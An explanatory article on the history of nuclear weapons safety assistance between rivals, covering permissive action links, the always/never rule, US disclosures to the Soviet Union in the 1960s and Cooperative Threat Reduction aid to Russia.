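# Nuclear weapons safety assistance between rivals without arms limits

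## What is nuclear weapons safety assistance, and why offer it to a rival?

Nuclear weapons safety assistance is information, training, equipment or money that one state gives another to improve the safety or security of nuclear weapons the other already has. It is meant to lower the risk of an accidental explosion or a launch without orders, which endangers other states too because another nuclear power may mistake it for an attack and retaliate. The United States told the Soviet Union about its weapon locks in the 1960s, worked with Russia on the Russian arsenal after 1991 and reportedly paid for a security programme in Pakistan, but did not give China the locks it asked for.

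By 1971 Washington and Moscow had both acknowledged the danger in writing. In the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), American officials wrote that a malfunction, a human failure, a misread incident or an unauthorized act could start a nuclear war despite the most elaborate precautions. The two governments promised to tell each other at once about any incident that might end in a detonation and create a risk of war. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, "as it deems necessary". Negotiators drafted the agreement alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but it does not limit arms, and it leaves each side to make its own weapons safer. With safety assistance, one side helps the other do this.

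Nuclear safety means preventing accidental detonation, for example in a fire or a fall. Nuclear security means preventing theft, seizure or unauthorized use of a weapon. The two usually require different measures, such as fireproof casings for safety and fences for security, though a few components serve both. Arms limits are binding restrictions on the number, type, readiness or use of weapons. The expected number of accidental detonations in an arsenal is roughly the number of weapons multiplied by the chance that a given weapon detonates by accident. Arms limits mostly reduce the number of weapons, while safety assistance reduces the chance per weapon, so a state can offer assistance even when arms talks are stuck or have not begun.

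### Always and never

Making a nuclear weapon safe is difficult because it also has to work when its owner wants it to. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, states the rule that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Its two requirements conflict because any part that blocks an accidental or unauthorized detonation might also block an authorized one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the always/never dilemma. War on the Rocks explains that it is hard to escape because deterrence is thought to depend on certain retaliation, even after a surprise attack, while political control depends on nobody firing without an order.

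By the 1960s, weapon design had sharpened the conflict. Crews kept the fissile core of early bombs outside the weapon until they needed it, but later "sealed-pit" warheads had the fissile material already inside. This solved the readiness problem but made both an accidental explosion and a use without orders more likely, according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*. Bombers carrying such weapons crashed at Goldsboro, North Carolina (1961), Palomares, Spain (1966) and Thule, Greenland (1968), according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. At Goldsboro, only one of the safety mechanisms on one of the aircraft's two bombs was left to prevent a detonation.

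The Pentagon has since defined "never" numerically. In normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime. In a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also not exceed one in a million. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, the lifetime limit means a chance of at most about one in 100,000 that any weapon detonates prematurely in normal conditions. These are design requirements, which engineers support with analysis and component tests. There have been too few accidents to measure rates that low.

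To reach one in a million, designers surround the parts that matter for detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray electrical energy, according to the Department of Defense handbook. Energy can pass through the barrier only by way of switches called stronglinks, each of which opens to a particular signal that lightning or static would be very unlikely to reproduce. Other parts, called weaklinks, are necessary for a detonation and fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the barrier gives way. Analysts credit a single stronglink with keeping energy out in all but about one in a thousand accidents. Two of them give 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, provided that they fail independently. That calculation would not hold if a single fire ruined both, which is why the two stronglinks open to different signals.

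### What the sensor and the lock do

One of the two stronglinks opens in response to the weapon's flight. An environmental sensing device (ESD), which the Pentagon handbook calls a trajectory sensing subsystem, blocks detonation unless the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop. For a missile warhead, those are hard acceleration, a period of free fall and then deceleration. A warhead that falls off a truck doesn't go through that sequence. The sensor also hinders a thief who has the warhead without the missile, but it doesn't stop a crew that has both and decides to fire.

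A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone, including the crew, from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorizing code, which somebody else can hold. It does not protect against fire or a fall, which is the job of the barrier, the stronglinks and the sensor. The lock and the sensor both have an early source in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958) by Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, who proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors.

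### Why Kennedy ordered locks for Europe

Concern about allies' access to American nuclear weapons led to the first locks. The Eisenhower administration had shared the weapons with NATO members, and around 1960 a team of American inspectors went to see who controlled them. In Germany and Turkey they found aircraft ready for take-off with usable US nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos weapons scientist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead. According to a 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. ALLIES HAVE NUCLEAR WARHEADS*, an Atomic Energy Commission official asked President Kennedy in late 1961 whether he realised that a Belgian pilot could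 start World War III.

The military did not want locks on nuclear weapons. In 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks", but a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that custody and control were already satisfactory. John Pender of the State Department read both papers. He was most troubled by the impression that units in the field would fire when they saw fit, without waiting for the president, according to documents in OpEd News' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (a reprint of a National Security Archive briefing). The Chiefs stated their side of the always/never conflict this way: "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." The locks were first called "prescribed action links", and as a concession to the Chiefs, "prescribed" was changed to "permissive", which sounded less restrictive.

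Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until planning for the locks was under way, according to the National Security Archive. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, engineers from the laboratory, which developed the locks, describe them as a practical way to improve presidential control. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of US forces.

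His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him the options a week earlier. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- keep American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it by force

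He thought the available hardware would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter troops from acting without authority. It was not enough to protect against seizure, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had built one yet. The cheapest programme cost $2.9 million and covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on quick alert, with completion due in June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest programme, which cost $23.4 million and was due to be completed in August 1964.

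Wiesner also answered the worry about readiness. He wrote that the hardware was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, but that a weapon would stay locked if the code never arrived from headquarters. However, any level of command could hold the code, down to the American custodian standing next to the weapon, and releasing it to him would restore the readiness of 1962. This is a fair answer, but it means that how well the lock prevents unauthorized use depends on the rules about who holds the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlock code at its missile silos in the United States to eight zeros, which the Air Force has denied.

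The generals came to accept the locks because they could then spread weapons out in a crisis, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, and still keep control of their use. The locks therefore made wider deployment acceptable as well as making each weapon safer.

The first electromechanical locks took a four-digit code. Later models took six digits and then twelve, and they disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries. Some accept several codes, so that one message can unlock a chosen group of weapons and leave the others locked. Designers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon. By 1964 scientists at the Livermore laboratory had shown that tampering with the lock could leave a weapon unusable until the factory rebuilt it, which is roughly what Wiesner had said was missing.

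Installing PALs took far longer than inventing them. In 1974, when two NATO members quarrelled (probably Greece and Turkey), the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and it took two more years to equip them all. Even then, much of the equipment was the simplest kind. Wiesner had offered mechanical combination locks as a stopgap for weapons that were hard to refit, and in 1981 such locks still protected about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States moved this slowly even with its own designs, its own laboratories and a presidential order, so there is little reason to expect a rival that had only heard about the locks to move faster.

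### External and integrated measures

The help a donor can give depends on where the protection is placed. An external measure is protection added around a weapon, such as fences, guards, railcars or sensors, and it reveals little about the weapon's design. For example, the equipment Washington bought for Pakistan included night-vision goggles for guards, along with helicopters and nuclear detection gear, according to Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms*, which summarises a 2007 New York Times report.

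An integrated measure is part of the weapon or its control system, so discussing it risks revealing the design. The modern PAL is the standard example. An engineer has to know how a weapon arms to fit one, and an American engineer can't explain one in detail without showing how an American weapon arms. According to the same New York Times report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), the Bush administration debated sharing PALs with Pakistan and decided that it could not.

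The line is somewhat blurry. A 1962-style mechanical lock over a socket reveals much less than a lock embedded in the electronics. A donor can also share the idea of a coded lock, and advice on who should hold the codes, without showing any circuitry.

### The case for helping a rival

Agnew, who later directed Los Alamos, concluded from his visit to those airfields that anybody who "joins the club" of nuclear states should get help with the locks. That position, which he stated in 2007, is about as broad as any that has been taken. The reasoning is mostly self-interest. A rival's accident or rogue launch could kill the donor's citizens or start a war that neither government wants, and the donor may know how to make such an event less likely. A lock does not increase the range, yield or number of the rival's weapons. It blocks only launches that the rival's leaders have not ordered, which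 the donor cannot deter by threatening those leaders.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), a study of when states share such technologies, points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without* (2025) applies the argument to AI, citing the PAL precedent for keeping a competitor safer in order to be safer oneself. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer could also advance that AI's capabilities, and suggests that it may be wiser to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

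Opponents of helping a rival have four main objections. A safer arsenal may encourage its owner to take more risks with it, an effect known as risk compensation. Help may look like acceptance of a state's decision to build the bomb, and so condone proliferation. Technical talks may leak secrets about how the donor's weapons work. And a politician who spends money on an enemy's nuclear weapons may lose votes.

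The historical cases are an uneven test of this because they differ in how much of a rival the recipient was and whether arms limits were in force. The Soviet Union of the 1960s was a full rival, and no treaty yet capped either side's arsenal. Russia in the 1990s was a former enemy, and cuts were already under way: *Nuclear Matters* (2008), a Pentagon guide, refers to unilateral and bilateral reductions since the early 1990s. Pakistan was a partner of the United States, with no agreed limits on its weapons. China was closer to a rival, also without limits, and Washington turned down its request. The Soviet case is therefore the only one in which help reached a full rival with no arms limits in force, and that help consisted of information.

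## What did the United States tell the Soviet Union about weapon locks?

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials told the Soviet Union that a nuclear weapon could carry a coded lock and why a government might want one. They also described some of the practice around such locks. They did not hand over a lock, a circuit diagram or a design, so Soviet engineers who wanted one would have had to build their own.

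The main accounts are a *Newsweek* article, "Shh! Let's Tell the Russians" (1969), and *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), a history of the PAL by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver. Two of the disclosures, a magazine article and a speech, were public. The others were private, and the evidence for them is mostly press reporting and officials' recollections from years later.

### The disclosures

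The first disclosure was a 1961 article in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a weekly with millions of readers. The Pentagon had helped to write it, and it appeared before Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Soviet diplomats could read the article by buying the magazine, and it did not commit the US government to anything.

Accidental war was soon in the newspapers too. On 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, a key electronic system failed at the headquarters of North American air defence, and for four minutes the United States seemed to be under nuclear attack. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, alerted all its stations, and crews rushed aircraft loaded with hydrogen bombs on to the runways. *Accidental War*, by Goldstein and Miller, takes this account from a New York Times report of April 1962, which Soviet officials could also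 have read. A lock would not have prevented the alarm, and would have mattered only if a crew had gone on to arm its bombs without an order.

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, was behind most of the later disclosures. He was a former Harvard law professor and was close to the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. In December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, he gave a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, about the control of nuclear weapons. American diplomats then pointed the speech out to their Soviet counterparts. Otherwise, Soviet analysts might have missed it among other American speeches or taken it for boasting.

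In 1963 McNaughton briefed a group of academics, who raised PALs at that year's Pugwash conference, part of a series in which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers. The academics could talk about locks without speaking for Washington, and a Soviet scientist could show interest without admitting that Soviet weapons had none. McNaughton also met Soviet officials in Chicago that year. That conversation carried more authority than the academics' remarks and would have been harder to disown.

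The United States also reportedly showed Soviet officials a film about the two-man rule, which requires two people to be present for any work on a nuclear weapon so that neither can act alone. This is the least certain of the disclosures. Any army can copy the rule without new equipment.

### An idea from an unfinished programme

The American locks were still at an early stage. In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described the available equipment as "development quality hardware", imperfect but good enough for a crash programme. He had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon so small that a lock was hard to fit. Even the smallest version of the programme was not due to be finished until half a year after the Ann Arbor speech.

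Washington was still making basic decisions about the locks while McNaughton was talking to the Soviets. In March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) raised the priority of the NATO lock programme. In August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman intercontinental missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. McNaughton was describing a precaution that his government had ordered for its weapons in Europe but had not yet decided to use on some of the missiles that most directly threatened the Soviet Union.

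He also had to avoid disclosing classified information. The White House memorandum that ordered the locks was marked "Secret" and "Restricted Data". US law barred officials from giving the Soviet Union Restricted Data on weapon design, but they could still say what a lock was for.

The details were also sensitive for a practical reason. The existing locks could not reliably protect a seized weapon, and the Soviet Union was the enemy most likely to overrun an American weapons store in central Europe. A circuit diagram would have shown the Soviet army how to get past the locks on any weapons it captured.

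The concept was useful even without a design. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist who advised the Kennedy administration, remarked on how simple it was. The main idea is that a weapon can be made unusable until someone enters a code from headquarters. The Soviet Union did not need American help to make a mechanical combination lock like the simplest American ones. A small electronic lock that resisted tampering was much harder to make, and Soviet engineers had to develop one themselves.

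### The debate in Washington

The case for telling the Soviets about the locks drew on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials feared that Soviet officers on the spot might decide for themselves to fire. Threats of retaliation could influence Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, but might do little to restrain a frightened officer who was out of touch with Moscow. A lock would prevent such an officer from firing without Moscow's approval.

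The fear had some basis. Khrushchev had seriously considered giving Fidel Castro direct command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including short-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, before he decided against it. The submarines the Soviet navy sent towards Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), the crews themselves had custody of such weapons at sea.

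Soviet control of warheads on land was much tighter than the Americans feared. A separate branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, kept the warheads in its own storage sites. Early Soviet ballistic missiles were kept on duty without warheads, and Podvig finds no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. If the directorate's personnel received an order with codes matching those the General Staff had distributed in advance, they would take the warheads out of storage, move them to the designated point and mount them on the missiles. Until then, officers at missile bases in Russia had no warheads to fire. Locks would therefore have added the most protection on ships and submarines, and fairly little at the missile bases at home.

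Opponents of sharing worried that locks would let Moscow put its forces on full alert in a crisis. A government that is unsure of its officers has a reason to keep warheads and missiles apart. With locks, it could mount the warheads and still expect nobody to fire before being ordered to. The United States would then face an opponent that could launch sooner. The worry is reasonable, since the Soviet storage system included a slow step that locks might have allowed Moscow to skip.

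However, the Soviet Union was dropping the slow step anyway. In the second half of the 1960s it deployed missiles in silos that could stay at higher readiness. Crews from the nuclear custody units installed the warheads and handed the armed missiles to the missile troops. Podvig attributes this change to the new missiles and does not mention locks. If he is right, the Soviet force would probably have gone on alert with or without locks, and an alert force without locks was worse for the United States than one with them.

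The second objection was political. Voters might conclude that their government was giving nuclear secrets to the enemy, and the government would find it hard to deny this without explaining what the secrets were. This probably helps explain why the United States used roundabout methods. An official could defend a speech in Michigan as reassurance for Americans and their allies, but could not have defended sending a delegation to Moscow with lock designs in the same way.

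Washington may also have gained by reassuring Moscow about West Germany. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of early US-Soviet nuclear cooperation, describes the Soviet government's anxiety about any step that would bring West Germany closer to having a nuclear weapon. A coded lock on an American weapon in Germany made it less likely that a German unit could use it without American consent, so news of the locks could have reassured Moscow even if no Soviet engineer copied one. This is an inference from what the two governments wanted at the time, and the argument in Washington was mainly about Soviet control of Soviet weapons.

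### Cooperation before arms control

No treaty limited either side's arsenal between 1961 and 1963, and earlier attempts at formal cooperation had gone badly. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan to let each country fly over the other's territory to check for war preparations. The Soviets rejected it two weeks later. A joint pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed its tests in September 1961.

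Relations improved in 1963, when the two governments set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Neither step capped the number of weapons or restricted their use. The first agreements to limit long-range missiles came in 1972.

McDonnell finds that nuclear cooperation between rivals is more likely to last when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think long term and when cheating is hard to hide. He cites nuclear safety and security agreements as good examples of cooperation that favors neither side disproportionately. The people who worried about a Soviet alert would have disagreed, because they thought better control might give Moscow a military advantage.

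The Soviet Union had promised nothing about the locks, so it could not cheat, and the United States could give its advice without solving the inspection problems that had complicated the test-ban talks. But the Americans would have no inspections or reports to show whether the Soviets had acted on the advice.

### Did the Soviets adopt the locks?

According to accounts that treat the disclosures as a success, the Soviet Union had comparable locks by the end of the 1960s. The evidence for Soviet locks includes an article by Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces from 1972 to 1985, and research by Stephen Meyer, an American political scientist who studied how the Soviet military would operate its nuclear weapons.

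Both accounts deserve some weight. Tolubko was in a position to know, though as a serving commander he had an obvious interest in telling readers that his missiles were under control, and he was unlikely to admit in a published article that some of them lacked locks. Meyer had no such motive, but he was working from outside a very secretive system.

Podvig's account makes it harder to believe that the Soviet government heard about locks in 1962 and hurried to install them. He writes that Soviet weapons at first had no blocking devices similar to PALs, and that these came "much later". Since he is describing the late 1950s, "much later" could just about include the end of the 1960s. But he adds that the Soviet Union paid little attention to effective command and control throughout the 1960s, while it was deploying its first generation of long-range weapons.

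Serious work on control began in the second half of the decade. Podvig traces it to a dispute known as the "small civil war", in which rival Soviet design bureaus wanted different missiles and defended them with different strategies. A high-level commission settled the dispute by recommending that Soviet forces be able to survive an attack and then retaliate. This required a command system that could still deliver orders after nuclear weapons had hit the country. While designing it, engineers studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They also required that the probability of an unauthorized launch be about as low as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig's source for that requirement is one man's recollection, some three decades later, which Gennady Khromov gave him in a 2002 interview.

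The command system that came out of this work differed from an American PAL. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The top leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels that a launch order would use. The launch order was separate, and the General Staff expected to wait for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before it went out. Podvig thinks that even the General Secretary, the Soviet leader, almost certainly could not give the order alone.

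A PAL blocks the weapon, while the preliminary command controls whether an order can reach it. Either can keep a missile crew from firing on its own authority, but only the PAL would also hinder a thief who took a warhead out of storage, because a stolen warhead no longer depends on the missile forces' communication channels. A statement that Soviet missiles could not be launched without a signal from the top would be true of both arrangements, so it doesn't show that Soviet engineers had put coded locks inside their warheads.

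Even firm proof that the Soviets built locks would not show why they built them. Soviet engineers could have taken the idea from McNaughton, read about it in the American press or thought of it themselves once armed missiles were in silos. They were already working to prevent unauthorized launch for reasons of their own. Proof of American influence would require a Soviet document or testimony from a Soviet participant linking the American disclosures to a decision in Moscow. Podvig describes the Soviet record on nuclear accidents as fragmentary and largely dependent on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews, which suggests such proof would be hard to find.

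It is well established that the Americans disclosed the idea of weapon locks, and there is good evidence that Moscow later had technical means of preventing an unauthorized launch. The claim that the disclosures led to those measures is an inference from the order of events. The disclosures may well have done no more than strengthen the position of Soviet officials who already wanted tighter control, and the public evidence can't rule out that the disclosures had no effect.

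### The 1971 agreement and the proposals of the 1980s

In September 1971 the two governments put part of what McNaughton had hinted at into an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each side promised to maintain its own safeguards, but most of the agreement deals with warnings. Each government must notify the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war, and must announce in advance any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

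The agreement bound Moscow, unlike the disclosures of the early 1960s. But it did not require either side to describe its locks, and its promise about safeguards was vague enough that a breach would have been hard to prove.

Several American specialists wanted to go further in the 1980s. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist, proposed in 1987 that the United States and the Soviet Union hold regular exchanges on PALs. Gerald Johnson, a physicist, supported the same kind of exchange, and Caldwell took up the subject again in 1989 with another physicist, Peter Zimmerman. Regular exchanges would have required both sides to share information, whereas in the early 1960s the Soviets had only needed to listen to the Americans.

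According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had never tried to explain to the United States the basic principles of its command system, including its emphasis on delayed retaliation. American officials saw the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. Podvig doubts that an explanation would have convinced them, and notes that they were very sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Regular meetings between specialists might have worked better than a public declaration, because the specialists could have asked questions.

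The political setting was favourable by the time Caldwell wrote. Hermann reports in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations* that when a group of former defense secretaries met in Atlanta in September 1987, several stressed the need to keep crises from turning into war. McNamara, who had been McNaughton's boss, said he would advise the next president to "push ahead" and test whether the Soviets would accept agreements that made crises less dangerous. That same month the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange notifications about missile launches and similar events. The centers were useful for communication but did not put locks on weapons.

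Exchanges on PALs faced objections that had mattered less in 1962. The Soviets already knew that locks existed, so a new exchange would have to offer something more specific to be worthwhile to them. But discussing the built-in American locks of the 1980s in detail could reveal secrets that sharing the basic idea in 1962 had not. If Soviet weapons already had good locks, the exchange would also bring little benefit for that risk. There was also still the worry that better control might make either side more willing to raise its alert level in a crisis.

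Supporters argued, reasonably, that specialists could address the secrecy problem by leaving out the circuits and discussing only how to manage the codes, including who holds them, how quickly they can reach a unit, and what happens if headquarters is destroyed. But those subjects were sensitive too, because an enemy who knew where the codes were and how they travelled would know what to attack to keep the weapons locked.

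## Did Cooperative Threat Reduction leave Russia's arsenal unconstrained?

Russia's arsenal was partly constrained while Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) was running. Treaties limited its long-range nuclear forces, and much of the programme's money helped Russia carry out the cuts. But CTR also paid to guard Russian warheads on trains and in storage. That work did not require Russia to own fewer warheads, and it continued for five years after Congress dropped the conditions it had originally attached to the aid.

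### The danger in 1991 and the Nunn-Lugar law

The Soviet Union began to break up after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Its nuclear weapons were spread over hundreds of bases and storage sites. More than 11,000 warheads were on long-range missiles and bombers in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were about to become separate states. Russia inherited more than 30,000 warheads, including short-range weapons and those in storage, according to unclassified estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

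American politicians feared that a republic's leaders, or a commander in the field, might take control of some of these weapons. They also feared theft. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2002) explains that the Soviet Union had never set up a comprehensive system for counting and tracking its nuclear materials. It had relied on isolated sites and physical barriers to keep outsiders out, and on the Communist regime to control the people inside. By 1992 the regime was gone and the new Russian state was struggling to pay its soldiers, including those guarding warheads.

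Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed that the Pentagon help, and the Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8. Their measure became part of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which let the president move up to $400 million from the defense budget. The money could fund the destruction of weapons, safeguards against their spread, and the transport, storage and guarding of weapons "in connection with their destruction". On paper, the law tied even guarding warheads to getting rid of them. It also let the president ask recipients to pay for the help in oil or minerals.

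Spending started slowly. Washington first had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" with each state, covering customs, taxes and the legal protection of American staff and contractors. Russia signed in June 1992, but Kazakhstan did not sign until December 1993. The George H. W. Bush administration thought the programme was premature and spent less than $30 million in the first year. By the end of 1994 the authority to spend $329 million of the first $1.2 billion had lapsed.

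### Dismantling missiles and protecting warheads

CTR paid for two kinds of work on nuclear weapons. One was dismantling missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, which supported the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The United States and the Soviet Union had signed that treaty in July 1991 to cut their long-range forces. The other was protecting warheads in transit and in storage, which would have been useful whether or not Russia made any cuts.

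At first, more of the money went to dismantling than to protecting warheads. The lines in Woolf's breakdown add up to about $540 million that the Pentagon had paid out for dismantling in Russia by January 2001, and about $200 million for warhead protection. The balance later shifted toward protection, as the Pentagon spent more on storage sites and the Department of Energy took on protecting the navy's and the missile forces' warheads.

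| What Congress funded | Fiscal years | $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismantling long-range weapons in Russia | 1993–2014 | 1,774 |
| Warhead transport, including blankets, railcars and accident response | 1992–2011 | 409 |
| Warhead storage sites (Pentagon) | 1995–2011 | about 840 |
| Russian navy sites (Department of Energy) | 2002–2012 | 368 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces sites (Department of Energy) | 2002–2012 | 675 |

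According to figures from the Congressional Research Service, Congress provided more money for protecting warheads than for dismantling Russian missiles, bombers and submarines. Warhead protection received roughly $2.3 billion, nearly all of it for work in Russia.

Russia may not have needed American money to meet its START limits. It had eliminated many of the weapons covered by the treaty before much aid arrived, and Clinton administration officials did not dispute that it could probably comply without help. They argued that the aid made the cuts faster and safer.

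The money made more difference in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All three had agreed in 1992 to return their weapons to Russia, but then began to question the commitment and complain about the cost. They went ahead after Washington promised to help pay. All three gave up their entire nuclear arsenals, but the warheads went into Russia's stockpile.

### Warheads deactivated and warheads destroyed

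By 31 January 2014, CTR had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads and eliminate 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines, according to the Pentagon agency that ran it.

Deactivating a warhead means taking it out of service, for example by removing it from its missile, and may leave it intact. Destroying one means taking it apart. Russia did this in its own plants, without American observers, and Russian officials repeatedly said that they had the means and did not need help. Critics pointed out in the 1990s that CTR had not led to the verified dismantlement of a single warhead. The Clinton administration replied that the programme "never set out to dismantle warheads directly".

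People often confuse removing warheads from service with destroying them. The policy analysts Finlay and Rojansky, for example, wrote that the programme had "eliminated" more than 7,000 warheads. The official figure supports only the weaker claim that about that many left active service. Some went on to dismantlement plants, but outsiders can't tell how many from the CTR numbers.

The programme came closest to tracking warheads through to their destruction with a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. The United States spent about $400 million on its design and construction, and it began accepting material in July 2006. But the two governments negotiated for years over how Americans could confirm what was inside. The United States did not know how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made, so it could not have told whether a container held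 material from a scrapped warhead or from an old stockpile.

### Blankets, railcars and fences

Nearly all of the warhead protection consisted of external measures, which allowed both sides to avoid discussing how the weapons worked. (The two countries' weapons laboratories went further under a separate agreement, the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.)

The first items were for transport. Russia was bringing warheads back from the other republics and concentrating them at fewer sites, and a warhead is easier to attack on a train than in a bunker. The Pentagon supplied Kevlar blankets, costing about $3 million, to protect warheads from small-arms fire. They arrived by June 1993, after the short-range warheads had already returned to Russia. The Pentagon also paid $21.5 million for kits that made Russian railcars safer and more secure, and provided storage containers, emergency vehicles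 and training for responding to transport accidents. The accident equipment was for nuclear safety, and most of the rest was for security.

The choice of equipment was not very systematic. Heather Wilson, a former White House official whom Woolf quotes, wrote that the list consisted largely of "notions picked up from cocktail party conversation" with the Russian delegation. The blankets and railcars were still sensible purchases, and nobody needed to enter a Russian weapons store to deliver them.

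Later the Pentagon paid for the trains themselves. Its budget request for 2014 describes about 48 trainloads carrying a total of 1,000 to 1,500 deactivated warheads. Some of the warheads were going from military bases to better-protected storage sites, and others to dismantlement plants.

Improving storage sites took longer. In April 1997 the two governments added $15 million to the warhead protection programme, bringing its total to $116 million (Arms Control Association, 1997). The Pentagon began with perimeter fencing as a "quick fix" for vulnerable sites, and planned to follow it with alarms and a computerised inventory of the warheads. But by early 2003 the 12th Main Directorate, which ran the warhead stores, had installed less than half of the fencing it had received, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

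The Russian navy was more cooperative. It let Americans into its sites, and by 2003 the Department of Energy had improved security at 33 of the 36 where it was working. The department usually began by installing hardened doors, better locks, fences and movable barriers to slow intruders down. It then added sensors, central alarm stations and electronic entry controls, and sometimes moved the guards closer to what they were guarding.

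In February 2005 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Bratislava and agreed to speed up the work. Russia then identified the remaining sites that needed upgrades. By October 2007 the US National Nuclear Security Administration had finished work at 25 sites on 11 missile bases, at a cost of about $150 million since 2003, or $6 million a site (NNSA 2007). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that both departments together had helped secure 62 warhead sites and spent about $920 million, including transport. They planned to help secure 35 more sites by the end of 2008.

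The United States itself restricted aid to "operational" sites, where Russia keeps some warheads and supports weapons in active service. The Department of Energy had planned to help 27 such sites belonging to the Russian navy. Other officials worried that better security there might improve Russia's ability to use its weapons, and in January 2003 new guidelines barred aid to most operational sites. By then the department had already improved security at some of the sites that the guidelines would have excluded. The restriction had a real drawback, because thieves can steal warheads from operational sites too.

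### How the Americans checked

American contracting rules required Russia to let officials confirm that the equipment was in place and working. Russia had equally strong reasons to keep foreigners away from its warheads. For several years it refused to say exactly how many storage sites needed help and would not let Americans visit the sites to design the upgrades. Agreements in February 2003 gave the Americans limited access.

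At Snezhinsk, a closed city that designs nuclear weapons, the Department of Energy assessed part of a building holding nuclear material from video and photographs because it could not visit. It had not tried this method anywhere else by early 2003. It had also spent about $1 million on upgrades to another building there without ever getting inside. A department official told GAO that the stricter rules in force by then would not have allowed this.

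By 1994 the Pentagon had not carried out any audits to confirm how Russia was using the aid, so Congress demanded regular reports. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2000), the reports for 1997 and 1998 were late and incomplete, and for some projects they included no finding on whether the aid was serving its purpose. In *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), GAO judged the oversight adequate, though some limitations remained.

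Even a perfect audit would have shown only what happened to the American equipment. An inspector who found an American fence around a bunker would know that the army had not sold the fence, but not how many warheads the bunker held or whether Russia planned to put them back on missiles. Russia would probably have refused access on any broader terms.

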